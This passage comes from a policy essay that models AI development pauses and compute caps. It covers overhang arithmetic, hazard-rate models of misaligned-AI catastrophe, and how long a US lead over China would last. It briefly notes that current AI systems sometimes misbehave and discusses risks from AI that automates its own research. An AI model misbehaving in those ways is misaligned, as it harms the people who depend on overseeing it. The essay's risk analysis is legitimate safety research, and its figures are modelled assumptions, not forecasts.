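Neither study accounts for AI systems that speed up research. Barnett's list consists of techniques that people found, and Whitfill and colleagues assume in their main model that a shortage of researchers never holds progress back. Both omissions matter more now. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic in 2026 and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the company's recent acceleration to help from AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But its estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration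 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The effect on a cap depends on whether AI researchers also need more chips for their experiments. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that if extra AI labour has roughly doubled the speed of progress, experimental compute can't be as tight a bottleneck as some economists believed, though he thinks it could become one later. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic had strong reasons to expand its research compute at the same time, which would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. This objection is plausible because Anthropic's total spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year, according to the list of findings in Epoch AI's *Publications*.

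Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI doubles the labour while research compute stays fixed, progress speeds up by 46 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if both double. On these numbers, a strict limit on research compute would remove about half of the benefit of AI researchers. A cap on the size of training runs would not directly reduce that benefit, but the AI researchers would improve more slowly.

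In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff, conditions close to those under a strict cap. In their model, this happens only if a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the pace of new improvements by more than 1 per cent. The size of that effect depends on whether earlier ideas make later ones easier or harder to find, and on how much more capable AI researchers become as algorithms improve.

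They express the threshold in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. (GPT-6 Astra led it with 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.) To reach the threshold, each extra point must make research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9 per cent since coding agents arrived, though it has been rising. Under a strict cap, progress would gradually slow down if the gain stayed below the threshold. If the gain rose above it, progress would speed up without more chips until something else ran short. The estimate is too rough to show how close the threshold is, but a cap that looks durable in 2026 could fail quickly after a modest improvement in AI's ability to do research.

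### A two-year cap in numbers

Effective compute is the product of hardware and algorithmic efficiency, so an overhang in it can be much larger than the growth in chips suggests. Suppose that during a two-year pause hardware doubles every six months and algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year. Hardware then grows 16-fold, algorithmic efficiency rises about 12-fold, and effective compute rises about 196-fold. If hardware instead doubles once a year and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as long as in the first case, hardware grows fourfold, efficiency rises 3.5-fold, and effective compute rises 14-fold.

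| Growth during the pause | Hardware | Algorithms | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware doubles every six months, algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year | 16 | 12 | 196 |
| Hardware grows 2.6-fold a year, algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year | 6.8 | 12 | 83 |
| Hardware doubles every year, algorithms improve at half the logarithmic rate | 4 | 3.5 | 14 |

These inputs are assumptions, not forecasts. The middle row uses the growth in compute capacity that Epoch AI measured in November 2026. Compared with that measurement, the first row's hardware figure looks too high. The slower rate for algorithms is about what Whitfill and colleagues' formula gives if experimental compute stops growing and β is 1.

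A 196-fold rise in effective compute would lengthen time horizons about elevenfold, from 27 hours to roughly 300, or seven working weeks, if they respond to compute as they did in the Llama and Qwen families. A 14-fold rise would take them to about 90 hours. The real effect could be larger, because time horizons in 2026 have grown about twice as fast as the trend used in that paper.

Much of the gain might not arrive at once. If companies can train new models up to the cap throughout the pause, they can use better algorithms as they find them. In the first row, their best system would already have 12 times the effective compute of the old frontier when the cap ended, leaving only the 16-fold growth in hardware. The full 196-fold jump would happen only if the pause banned new frontier models but let researchers keep improving algorithms. If the pause also banned capability research, the algorithmic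 part of the jump would be much smaller.

Algorithms that work better at larger scale are an exception. A developer who had compared the transformer with the LSTM only at 10^15 operations would have seen a sixfold advantage for the transformer, with little sign of how much it would grow. The first much larger run after a cap ends could therefore benefit from both more hardware and better algorithms whose full effect nobody had yet seen.

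Without a pause, effective compute would rise at least as much over the same two years, but in steps. If a developer released a model every four months, a 196-fold rise would take six models, each with about 2.4 times the effective compute of the one before. The developer could study each model before training the next. So the pause doesn't increase the total AI progress by the end of the two years, but it may remove the chance to study intermediate models.

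### When a pause ends under the cap

A pause can also end with the cap still in force, if developers train the kind of system the pause was meant to prevent. Suppose that system needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best model. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, developers would reach it in about 2.4 years without a cap, and in 5.5 years through algorithmic progress alone. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, they would need 1.8 years without a cap and 3 years with algorithms alone. Even a cap that fails this way would delay the system by about one to three years on these assumptions.

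Training compute would not jump suddenly, because the cap would still apply, so this ending would be less abrupt than lifting the cap. But no government would set its date. Regulators who watch the size of training runs would see nothing unusual, so they might not know that the pause had failed until somebody tested the model or it caused harm. The developer might also be a small company that had never handled a dangerous system.

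Once a model able to automate AI research existed, a training cap would do little to limit its use. Running it would take far fewer chips than training it, and Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* that it might improve algorithms quickly just by running. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, much faster than compute. Governments would then have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them. Barnett considers monitoring use so much harder that he thinks the better policy is never to train such a model. He also notes that restrictions on human researchers would lose much of their force once AI systems could do the research.

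### Whether a cap leads to unfamiliar designs

Some critics of caps worry about the direction of research as well as its speed. If companies can't improve their products with larger training runs, better algorithms become the main way to compete. The largest legal run also gets cheaper each year, so more companies and universities can work at the frontier. Barnett thinks strong caps might push researchers toward methods that need less compute. These could include a kind of AI very different from current language models. Safety researchers have spent years learning to test and monitor language models, and some of that work might not carry over to it.

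However, companies already have strong reasons to look for such designs. A method that halved the cost of training would be very valuable to a company that spends billions on compute, with or without a cap. Epoch AI doubts that large gains at fixed compute are easy to find, since researchers would probably have found them already. A cap would also make new designs harder to test. One researcher who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 says that many ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Companies under a cap might also earn less and have weaker AI assistants, which would slow the search for all kinds of algorithms.

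The strength of this effect probably depends on how low the cap is and how long it lasts. Under a two-year cap set at the size of the largest existing training run, companies could still run serious experiments with language models, and most would probably keep refining them. A low cap lasting ten years would give them much more reason to abandon that approach. But while the cap lasted, it would limit how far anyone could scale up a new design. Without a cap, a company that found the same design could immediately train it on its largest cluster.

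## How dangerous a faster resumption is

In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose opposed a pause largely because capabilities could jump suddenly when it ends. Developers make an AI system safer by observing its behavior, correcting it and checking the result. Nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so Belrose thinks safety depends on this feedback being fast relative to the growth in capabilities. When capabilities rise in small steps, developers can also use a system they have already tested to help check the next one. After a large jump, the new system may be far more capable than its developers and every AI tool they trust.

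Belrose attributes almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI to such jumps. Much more pessimistic people share part of this premise. She cites Nate Soares of MIRI, who compares building safe AI to building a space probe because engineers may be unable to repair either after launch.

She also expects safety research to go badly during a pause, because researchers could test their ideas only on existing models. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study, and she argues that their theories from that period achieved little and sometimes misled the field. The comparison with the years before GPT-3 was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because a pause starting in late 2026 would leave researchers with systems that can work alone for hours and sometimes misbehave in ways worth studying.

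One commenter on Belrose's essay argued that the total time available for safety work matters more than smooth progress, and would accept a small jump in capabilities in return for a moderate delay. The commenter was more pessimistic than Belrose about how hard alignment is, and more hopeful that research on current models would help with powerful ones. The commenter also argued that progress would not be smooth even without a pause, because AI speeds up AI research, so a pause would make a fast takeoff worse by less than it first appears.

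If the extra time in a delay-only pause produces nothing useful, the commenter's main reason for accepting a jump no longer applies. A pause is therefore hardest to defend if nobody learns anything for a year and development then rushes ahead. Even then, whether the world is in more danger depends on how the risk builds up.

### State hazard, step hazard and speed

A hazard rate is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the monthly hazards, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 per cent. A probability of 75 per cent corresponds to an H of 1.386. Hazards from different sources can be added, so it is easier to work with H and convert to a probability at the end.

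State hazard builds up with time, and step hazard with gains in capability. Suppose the state hazard is h per month, the step hazard is k per unit of capability gained, and developers advance at v units a month. Then:

hazard per month = h + k × v

Gaining one unit takes 1/v months, so:

hazard per unit gained = h/v + k

Doubling the speed halves the state hazard for that unit, because the dangerous systems of that stage are the frontier for half as long, but it doesn't change the step hazard. If this formula is right, developers who will pass through a dangerous stage anyway should do it quickly.

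In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply the same reasoning to technology as a whole. If the world has to pass through dangerous levels of technology to reach safe ones, moving faster lowers the total risk. If it stops forever at a level with any hazard, a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. In one illustration, the present hazard is 0.1 per cent a year and the chance of long-term survival is 65 per cent. A ten-year leap forward raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. On the same figures, a two-year standstill in all technology would lower it by only about 0.1 points.

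That result assumes that all technologies speed up or slow down together. The two economists note that delaying a dangerous technology while protective ones advance may be safer than speeding up or slowing down everything, and a pause limited to frontier AI is closer to this selective delay. Their state-risk argument is therefore a serious objection to stopping all technology forever but a weak one to a short AI pause.

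### A year in which nobody learns anything

To apply the formula to AI, we need a path for capabilities and a hazard at each point along it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) starts from the AI Futures Project's worked example, which uses that group's own judgments for the takeoff period (18 months) and the probability of catastrophe at full speed (75 per cent).

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, also assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling the compute used for research doubles the speed of research. By the end of the takeoff period, better AI also makes research ten times faster for the same compute. State hazard and step hazard are equal at full speed, and both rise steeply enough that three quarters of the danger falls in the upper half of the capability range. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period ends.

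Progress in this scenario is uneven even without a pause. Research speeds up 28-fold over the 18 months, and developers cover the upper half of the capability range in the last three months. Suppose a developer pauses for 12 months at the start of the takeoff period, when AI has just become able to automate software engineering, and safety research achieves nothing.

During the pause, the existing AI adds a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, or 0.028 over the year, but no step hazard, because capabilities aren't rising. Meanwhile, the developer's compute quadruples, so research resumes at twice the speed it would have had at that stage without a pause. It remains faster throughout, though the advantage falls to about 35 per cent by the end.

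The developer therefore finishes the takeoff period about 11 months after resuming, instead of 18, and covers the upper half of the capability range in 2.1 months instead of 2.9. State hazard falls by 0.201 because each dangerous system is at the frontier for less time. Step hazard doesn't change, because the total gain in capability is the same.

| | No pause | 12-month pause at the start |
|---|---|---|
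| State hazard while waiting | 0 | 0.028 |
| State hazard during development | 0.693 | 0.492 |
| Step hazard | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Cumulative hazard | 1.386 | 1.213 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 75% | 70.3% |

A pause in which nobody learns anything lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because the developer waits a year with a fairly safe AI and then spends less time with very dangerous ones. If safety research achieves nothing, the last system in the scenario has about 250 times the state hazard of the first, so one day with it is as dangerous as about eight months with the first.

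The rapid catch-up that critics of a pause fear reduces the risk here. If the developer resumed at the old speed, as in AI Impacts' restart model, the pause would add the 0.028 from waiting with no reduction to offset it, and the probability of catastrophe would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

However, the reduction depends on several assumptions, including when the pause begins, because a later pause means waiting with a more dangerous AI. A 12-month pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, and one that begins in month 15 raises it by 7.7 points. So a pause saved for the last moment, as some proposed in the 2023 debate, would do harm if it came too late and nobody learned anything from it.

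The result also requires state hazard to rise steeply with capability. If the same total state hazard were spread evenly over the 18 months, the pause would raise the risk by about 4.6 points. Catching up would still save time, but the takeoff period would end 5.2 months later than without a pause, and each extra month would be as dangerous as any other.

The assumption that the danger ends with the takeoff period is harder to accept. Gan suggests that it might end because top-level AI that is still under control could help to align its successors. But if safety research has achieved nothing, it is hard to see why the most capable AI would be safe. If state hazard stayed high, a catastrophe would be almost certain eventually, and getting through the takeoff period faster would not bring lasting safety.

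Other inputs change the size of the effect more than its direction. With a 36-month takeoff period, the same pause lowers the risk by 2.3 points. Some other forecasts put the risk at full speed closer to 25 per cent than to 75. If it is 25 per cent and every hazard falls in proportion, the pause lowers the risk by about 2.7 points.

### The same delay as a steady slowdown

A government could instead make developers go slower throughout. In one of Gan's examples, rules reduce the share of compute used for capability research from 50 per cent to 7.7 per cent, which lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, the probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points.

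The slowdown lengthens every stage, including the most dangerous ones. The developer advances about 2.5 times more slowly at the start and 1.3 times more slowly at the end. The early pause adds all its delay at the start and shortens the later stages.

Another rule lets developers use only older AI models for research. With a 21-month lag, this rule raises the risk by 16.8 points if nobody learns anything, because it slows research most near the end, when the frontier has recently moved fastest. Amodei's proposed 60- to 90-day wait would also delay the use of new models for research, but for much less time, so the 16.8-point figure shouldn't be applied to it.

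These results are the reverse of what Belrose's argument would lead us to expect. The slowdown comes out worse than a standstill followed by a rush, even though it gives developers more time with every system. But the formula assumes that the step hazard of a gain in capability is the same whether developers take a week or a year over it, while Belrose's feedback argument implies that going slowly reduces the hazard.

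### When hurrying makes each step more dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model transition risk, which corresponds to step hazard, by making the hazard per month proportional to speed, v, raised to a power, ζ (zeta). The step hazard for a given gain in capability is then proportional to v^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the total step hazard, as in Gan's scenario. Going faster lowers the total if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1.

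If ζ is 2, step hazard per month is proportional to the square of speed. A developer that doubles its speed then has four times the step hazard per month for half as many months, so the same gain in capability carries twice the step hazard. In the example of the 12-month pause, faster research after the pause would add about 0.287 of step hazard. It would still reduce state hazard by 0.201, and waiting would still add 0.028. Cumulative hazard would therefore rise by 0.114, and the probability of catastrophe by about 2.7 percentage points, to 77.7 per cent.

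The table gives the change in that probability, in percentage points, for three ways of delaying development by up to a year. In every case, safety research is assumed to achieve nothing.

| Step hazard per month grows with | Pause, then full speed | Pause, then the old speed | Steady slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | −4.7 | +0.7 | +5.4 |
| Speed squared | +2.7 | +0.7 | +1.6 |
| Speed cubed | +10.2 | +0.7 | −1.6 |

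Only the −4.7 and the +5.4 are Gan's own results. The other figures come from changing the exponent or the speed of resumption in the same equations. The early pause followed by full speed changes from helpful to harmful at an exponent of about 1.6.

In the squared case, both speeding up and slowing down raise the risk, because state and step hazard are assumed to be equal at full speed. If we count each as 1, the total is 1/v + v, where v is speed relative to full speed. The total is 2 at full speed and 2.5 at double or half speed. If step hazard made up more than half of the risk at full speed, some slowing would reduce the total.

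A pause followed by a rush does badly at high exponents because the speed is so uneven. Suppose a developer has two months to make a certain amount of progress. If it goes at speed 1 in both months, the squares of its speeds add up to 2. If it stops for the first month and goes at speed 2 in the second, they add up to 4, so it makes the same progress by the same date with twice the step hazard.

Judging by the middle column, a regulator might limit the harm by keeping developers to the old speed after the pause. Developers would then cross every stage as fast as they would have without a pause, so it wouldn't matter how step hazard depends on speed. A pause in which nobody learned anything would add only the danger of waiting, which is small if the pause comes early. Belrose doubts that governments would manage such a careful exit. She expects the end of a pause to become a political fight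 that has little to do with the state of safety research.

### How hazard might depend on speed

There are good reasons to think the exponent is above 1. Some safety work takes calendar time however much compute a developer has. People need weeks to read test results and argue about them, and some faults appear only after customers have used a system for a while. If the next system arrives in half the time, more of these faults may carry over to it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) argue similarly in *Technology Speed Limits* that expanding a technology slowly lets society learn whether it is dangerous and gives people time to reduce the harm. They also suggest that harm may be harder to reduce once the technology is widely used.

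However, AI systems already do much of the testing. If testing speeds up as much as research does, developers can run as many tests on each new system as before, in less time. The extra chips built during a pause could run those tests. In that case the exponent could stay close to 1, except for work that requires people or calendar time.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer another reason why speed may do less harm than the formula suggests. A single safety effort can sometimes cover several risky developments happening at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases, for example, reduces the risk from every biological experiment under way. Faster technological development therefore gives a planner more reason to spend on safety. In their model, if the planner always chooses the best policy and is already spending on safety, a brief acceleration lowers risk for any exponent below 1 + β/(γ−1).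 Here β measures how strongly the hazard responds to safety spending, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With β above 1, as they assume, and γ between 1 and 2, which fits standard estimates, the threshold is above 2, so a brief acceleration would lower risk in the squared case.

But the model assumes a planner who weighs all the costs and benefits and can make everyone obey, which is very different from companies rushing to use two years of new chips. The two economists warn that their result could weaken or reverse if policy is bad, and that their formula exaggerates how often one safety effort can cover several risks. For example, every laboratory needs some safety equipment of its own. Their argument is a reason to have strong safety rules ready before development resumes, but it gives little reassurance about resuming without them.

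Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high. *Strategy* (2026), a post on the business blog 2PM, treats the paper as a case against pausing technology in general. But a passage the post quotes from the paper includes an exception for cases where the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, in which faster growth increases transition risk. The passage also compares growth rates that continue indefinitely, whereas a one-year pause followed by fast growth doesn't keep growth at zero.

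No one has measured how the hazard from AI depends on the speed of development. There has been no AI catastrophe to count, and smaller incidents might follow a different pattern. Researchers could study whether developers that release models at shorter intervals miss serious faults more often, but these developers also differ in their methods, customers and how much they disclose. The exponent is therefore a matter of judgment, and the plausible range includes values at which a rushed resumption helps and values at which it does serious harm. Belrose's mechanism makes an exponent above 1 more likely than one below it, but we can't infer from it whether the exponent is above 1.6.

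### When safety research achieves something

Researchers can make progress on safety during a pause even if it ends without an alignment solution. In Gan's scenario, the knowledge gained from a month of safety research at the usual level of effort (5 per cent of compute) reduces all later hazard, both state and step, by 8.3 per cent. If the developer moves its capability researchers' compute to safety work during the pause, this knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast.

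A 12-month pause of this kind at the start of the takeoff period removes about 89 per cent of the later hazard. The cumulative hazard falls from 1.386 to about 0.15, and waiting adds another 0.01. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75 per cent to 15, provided that the developer resumes at the old speed. The probability is 20 per cent for a similar pause that begins six weeks later and ends with a return to full-speed research. The difference probably comes mostly from the faster resumption, which leaves less time for safety research to continue while capabilities rise. So once safety research works, hurrying raises the risk even when the hazard of each step doesn't depend on speed.

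These figures depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan chose the 8.3 per cent so that a year's pause with ordinary safety research would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. The AI Futures Project judged that well-run risk limits would bring the risk to 40 per cent, and Gan assumed that those limits were equivalent to a 12-month pause. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the probability of catastrophe, so someone who thinks a year of it would achieve little has no reason to accept the 15 per cent.

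But the pause still helps in the scenario if research is much less productive. At a quarter of the assumed rate, a well-timed pause with extra safety research lowers the risk by about 21 points, to 54 per cent. That would still count as a failure to solve alignment, but the world would be much safer than without the pause. If the developer uses all the freed compute to serve customers, the pause lowers the risk by less, about 12 points with the original productivity and 6 points with a quarter of it. In this kind of pause, which is one of the AI Futures Project's options, the developer learns only what it can without dedicated compute, such as by studying the systems it already runs.

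Research done during a pause could offset the added danger of a rushed resumption. If step hazard grows with the square of speed, a year of research would have to remove about 8 per cent of the later hazard, which is roughly what one month of ordinary research achieves at Gan's assumed rate. If step hazard grows with the cube of speed, the research would have to remove about 28 per cent. A year of work by the leading companies might well remove 8 per cent without solving alignment. Removing 28 per cent is much less certain, especially if the methods fail on more capable systems.

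One of Gan's scenarios uses assumptions close to Belrose's doubts about research on old models. Half of the safety knowledge gained at the start loses its value by the end of the takeoff period, while research becomes three times as productive as models improve. A 12-month pause at the start then lowers the risk from 75 to 30 per cent, and delaying the pause until month 9.2 lowers it to 27 per cent. An early pause therefore keeps most of its value, provided that research on early models works at all. Waiting for better models also means that mistakes in timing do more harm, because the current AI becomes more dangerous every month.

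A government could try to prevent a rush by limiting the monthly hazard, as assessed by outside experts, and letting development continue only as fast as the limit allows. In the scenario, this works well if safety research is productive. If the research is weak, the limit can hold developers for years at a stage where their AI is already dangerous, and even a low monthly hazard can add up to a very high one over that time. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, the limit that Gan tests delays development by 52 months and raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 95 per cent.

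Keeping to the old speed avoids that trap because the schedule is fixed. If compute quadruples in a year, a developer then needs only 12.5 per cent of its compute for capability research to repeat the path it would have followed with 50 per cent. It can use the rest for safety research or for customers. Gan also considers a stricter version in which all compute goes to safety research during the pause. At the assumed productivity, the risk falls to 2 per cent if the spare compute stays in safety research afterwards, but customers get no service for 30 months. If most of the spare compute goes back to customers when development resumes, the risk is 9 per cent, and customers lose about half the value of two years of service.

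A slow resumption would be hard to enforce. Regulators would have to tell safety research from capability research, though the two often use the same methods. They would also have to stop companies from using better algorithms to go faster with the same compute. Gan's equations leave out algorithmic progress during the pause, so the 12.5 per cent share would be too high if researchers had found better algorithms in that time. A developer that resumes at the old speed loses a full year to any rival that never stopped, but it can win back more than half of that year by the end of the takeoff period if it rushes.

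## What happens to the lead of a careful developer or country

A developer six months ahead of its closest rival can stop for several months and still reach the next level of AI first. If its newest model behaves alarmingly in tests, it can hold the model back, look for the cause and train it again. A developer with no lead falls behind a rival whenever it does this. Many people who worry about AI therefore see a lead as a reserve of time, which they would rather use late, when systems are more dangerous and researchers can study the model that actually worries them.

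A leader that pauses alone uses its lead early. If it learns nothing during the pause, it may have no time left when a later model gives researchers something definite to work on. The risk calculations in the previous section leave out this loss of time because they cover only one developer with no rival.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country to the same scenario. If both countries race at full speed through the takeoff period, the probability of catastrophe is 80 per cent. If the leader pauses for 12 months at the start to do safety research, the probability falls to 29 per cent. A leader that had already used up its lead on an empty pause could not do this without falling behind, so the empty pause could raise the probability of catastrophe by as much as 51 percentage points.

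But anyone who makes this argument has to explain why researchers would learn so much during the second pause when they learned nothing during the first. One answer could be that the later models are better to study. If the first pause failed because alignment is very hard, though, the second would probably have failed too, and the leader gave up little by pausing early.

### How a rival catches up

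In Gan's model the rival advances through its own research and by copying methods developed at the frontier. Its speed is:

rival's speed = a + δ × G

Here a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. While the leader moves ahead, there is always something new to copy. When the leader halts, the gap shrinks and copying slows down, until the rival has only its own research to rely on. The catch-up time is then:

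T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Suppose a rival is 100 units, or six months, behind the leader and takes 12 months to catch up once the leader halts. Before the halt, the rival gains 16.7 units a month, 13.3 of them from copying. After the halt, it closes 69 units of the gap in the first six months and the remaining 31 in the next six. By the end it is gaining only 3.4 units a month, because it has nothing left to copy.

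Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimates of the lead and the catch-up time to calculate how much of the rival's progress must come from copying. With a catch-up time of 12 months, the share is 94 per cent for a four-month lead, 80 per cent for six months and 58 per cent for eight months. In the full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, a rival six months behind gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from copying. Nobody has measured this share directly, and the calculated figures would change if the estimated catch-up time were wrong.

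The simple formula assumes the rival's own research stays constant, but the rival's stock of chips keeps growing. In the full model, if both countries paused for a year and the rival then resumed alone, it would close the same gap in 8.6 months instead of 12. After a two-year pause, it would need only 5.7 months. The gap between the two countries' best models would not change during the pause, so a leader that judged its safety margin by that gap would not see the margin shrink.

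Catch-up time also depends on how much compute the rival starts with. In this table, the rival always starts six months behind. The compute shares follow from Gan's assumption that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research.

| Rival's research compute as a share of the leader's | Initial progress from copying | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 7% | 61% | 9.1 months |
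| 18% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 50% | None | 6.0 months |
| 100% | None | 4.4 months |

A rival that has as much compute as the leader and mostly does its own research can catch up in less time than its lag, because it now has more chips than the leader had at the same stage. A six-month lead can then allow a pause of little more than four months, but it can allow a pause of a year if the rival mostly copies the leader.

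### Whether a lost lead comes back

A leader that pauses can still finish first after a rival catches up. In one of Gan's examples, the leader halts for 36 months while the rival continues. The rival overtakes it, but the leader still finishes the takeoff period first, less than four months after resuming. Once the rival is in front, it has nobody to copy and must rely on its own research, which is only 13 per cent as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability. The leader also resumes with three years of new chips.

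To model a delay-only pause, we can set the benefit of safety research to zero in the same equations. The probability of catastrophe is then about 79 per cent if both countries race, and about 74 per cent if the leader first halts for 12 months. The pause uses up the whole lead, but the leader regains a lead of about four months by the end of the takeoff period. As in the calculation without a rival, the risk falls because the leader passes through the most dangerous stage faster.

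In this model, a lead that comes from having far more compute can recover after a pause, but a head start over an equally well-equipped rival would not. Even a temporary loss of the lead could do lasting harm if the rival used its time ahead to, for example, break into the former leader's computer networks.

These results assume that the danger ends as soon as one country completes the takeoff period, perhaps because it can then stop the other country's AI from causing a catastrophe. If each country's AI stays dangerous until that country has finished, the risk is 99 per cent in a race and 94 per cent after a 12-month pause by the leader, even with useful safety research. In that case, finishing first helps little unless the leader's safety methods spread. If the rival adopts half of the leader's progress on safety, the same pause lowers the risk to 47 per cent.

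### National rules that raise the world's risk

A leader that slows down instead of stopping can stay ahead as long as its research moves at least as fast as the rival's own. In Gan's scenario, this takes only about 0.86 per cent of the leader's compute. But the leader would have almost no time to respond if the rival sped up. If the leader puts only 0.5 per cent of its compute into capability research, the rival overtakes it after about 20 months.

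A slowdown can make the world less safe even if the leader stays ahead. Gan returns to two rules from the previous section, the ceiling on monthly risk and the requirement to use older AI models for research. The probability of catastrophe from the leader's AI alone falls from 75 per cent to 65 per cent under the ceiling and to 68 per cent under the older-model rule. But when a rival races at full speed, both rules raise the world's risk, even though the leader keeps its lead.

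| Leader's policy while the rival races | World's risk | From the leader's AI | From the rival's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| Older AI models for research | 87% | 51% | 36% |
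| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% |

(Because of rounding, the last two columns do not always add up to the first.)

The ceiling and the older-model rule slow the leader most near the end of the takeoff period, when AI is most dangerous. The rival then has time to reach nearly the same level with fewer precautions, so the world has two very dangerous AI programmes. A low research share spreads the delay over the whole period and does much better. But a government can cut the share too far. At 0.85 per cent, the takeoff period lasts 47 months and the world's risk is 67 per cent, nearly all of it from the rival.

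These figures assume that the leader's safety research works and that the rival learns about safety half as fast. The mechanism doesn't depend on the exact numbers, though, and it suggests that a leader acting alone does better by stopping early than by slowing down late. The previous section has the same result for a developer with no rival.

### The American lead in late 2026

How long the United States could pause AI development depends on the size of its lead, and estimates made in 2026 differ. According to ABC News, Dario Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Brookings puts the gap at several months or more. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that the gap could reach nine months.

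Benchmark scores are more confusing. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence found Chinese models 6 per cent behind American ones in June, compared with an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 per cent in October. But by December the best American model scored 65 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model scored 47.

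Much of that apparent change came from Artificial Analysis revising its index in late October to add real software engineering, scientific research and more unpublished questions. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world under the old version and twelfth under the new one. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, a commentary on why American models are ahead again, the AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) thinks the harder tests may expose a difference that older benchmarks missed. Long research and engineering tasks are the more relevant measure for a pause, because the abilities they test speed up AI development. It is still hard to convert either kind of score into months of lead.

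The difference in compute is much clearer. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range from 36,000 to 141,000. It is one of the largest AI data centres in China but has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, and Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Huawei produces roughly 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026).

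If Chinese developers had 7 per cent of American research compute, their catch-up time under Gan's model would be about nine months. The comparison is rough because one site's compute doesn't measure a country's total research compute. Chinese companies have also used smuggled Nvidia chips and rented others abroad, so their real share could be higher and the catch-up time shorter. Still, the evidence on compute supports the idea that China relies heavily on copying and would slow down if the United States stopped.

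The US government and AI companies are now trying to reduce that copying. In November they moved to block smuggled chips, chips rented outside China and the use of American models' outputs for training (Parekh 2026, *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*). In Gan's scenario, halving the rate of copying adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time. If the leader uses the extra time for a longer pause with safety research, the world's risk falls from 29 to 18 per cent. Slowing the rival's own research by 25 per cent adds about 1.5 months and brings the risk to 24 per cent.

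People who agree on the size of the lead still disagree about whether it is worth preserving. In a 2026 paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies can secure a commanding lead through tighter controls on chips and copying, but that the opportunity may not last long. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* supports a longer lead because it would give the United States more time to manage risks and more influence in negotiations. On this view, a pause that produced no alignment solution would waste a valuable lead.

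Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American lead is already large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland expects to need many years and thinks the lead is "nowhere near that long", so he would rather use it to seek an agreement with China.

The lead matters most to someone who thinks alignment needs about a year of extra work at the right moment. If alignment needs ten years, a lead of six to twelve months is too short, and losing it matters less for alignment. Losing it might still greatly affect who holds power afterwards. That concern is a large part of Amodei's case against pausing, since he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

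### Careful companies and their rivals

Companies have less room to pause than countries. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and several have enormous amounts of compute. By Gan's formula, a rival three months behind with equal compute would take about two and a half months to catch a leader that paused, even without copying anything.

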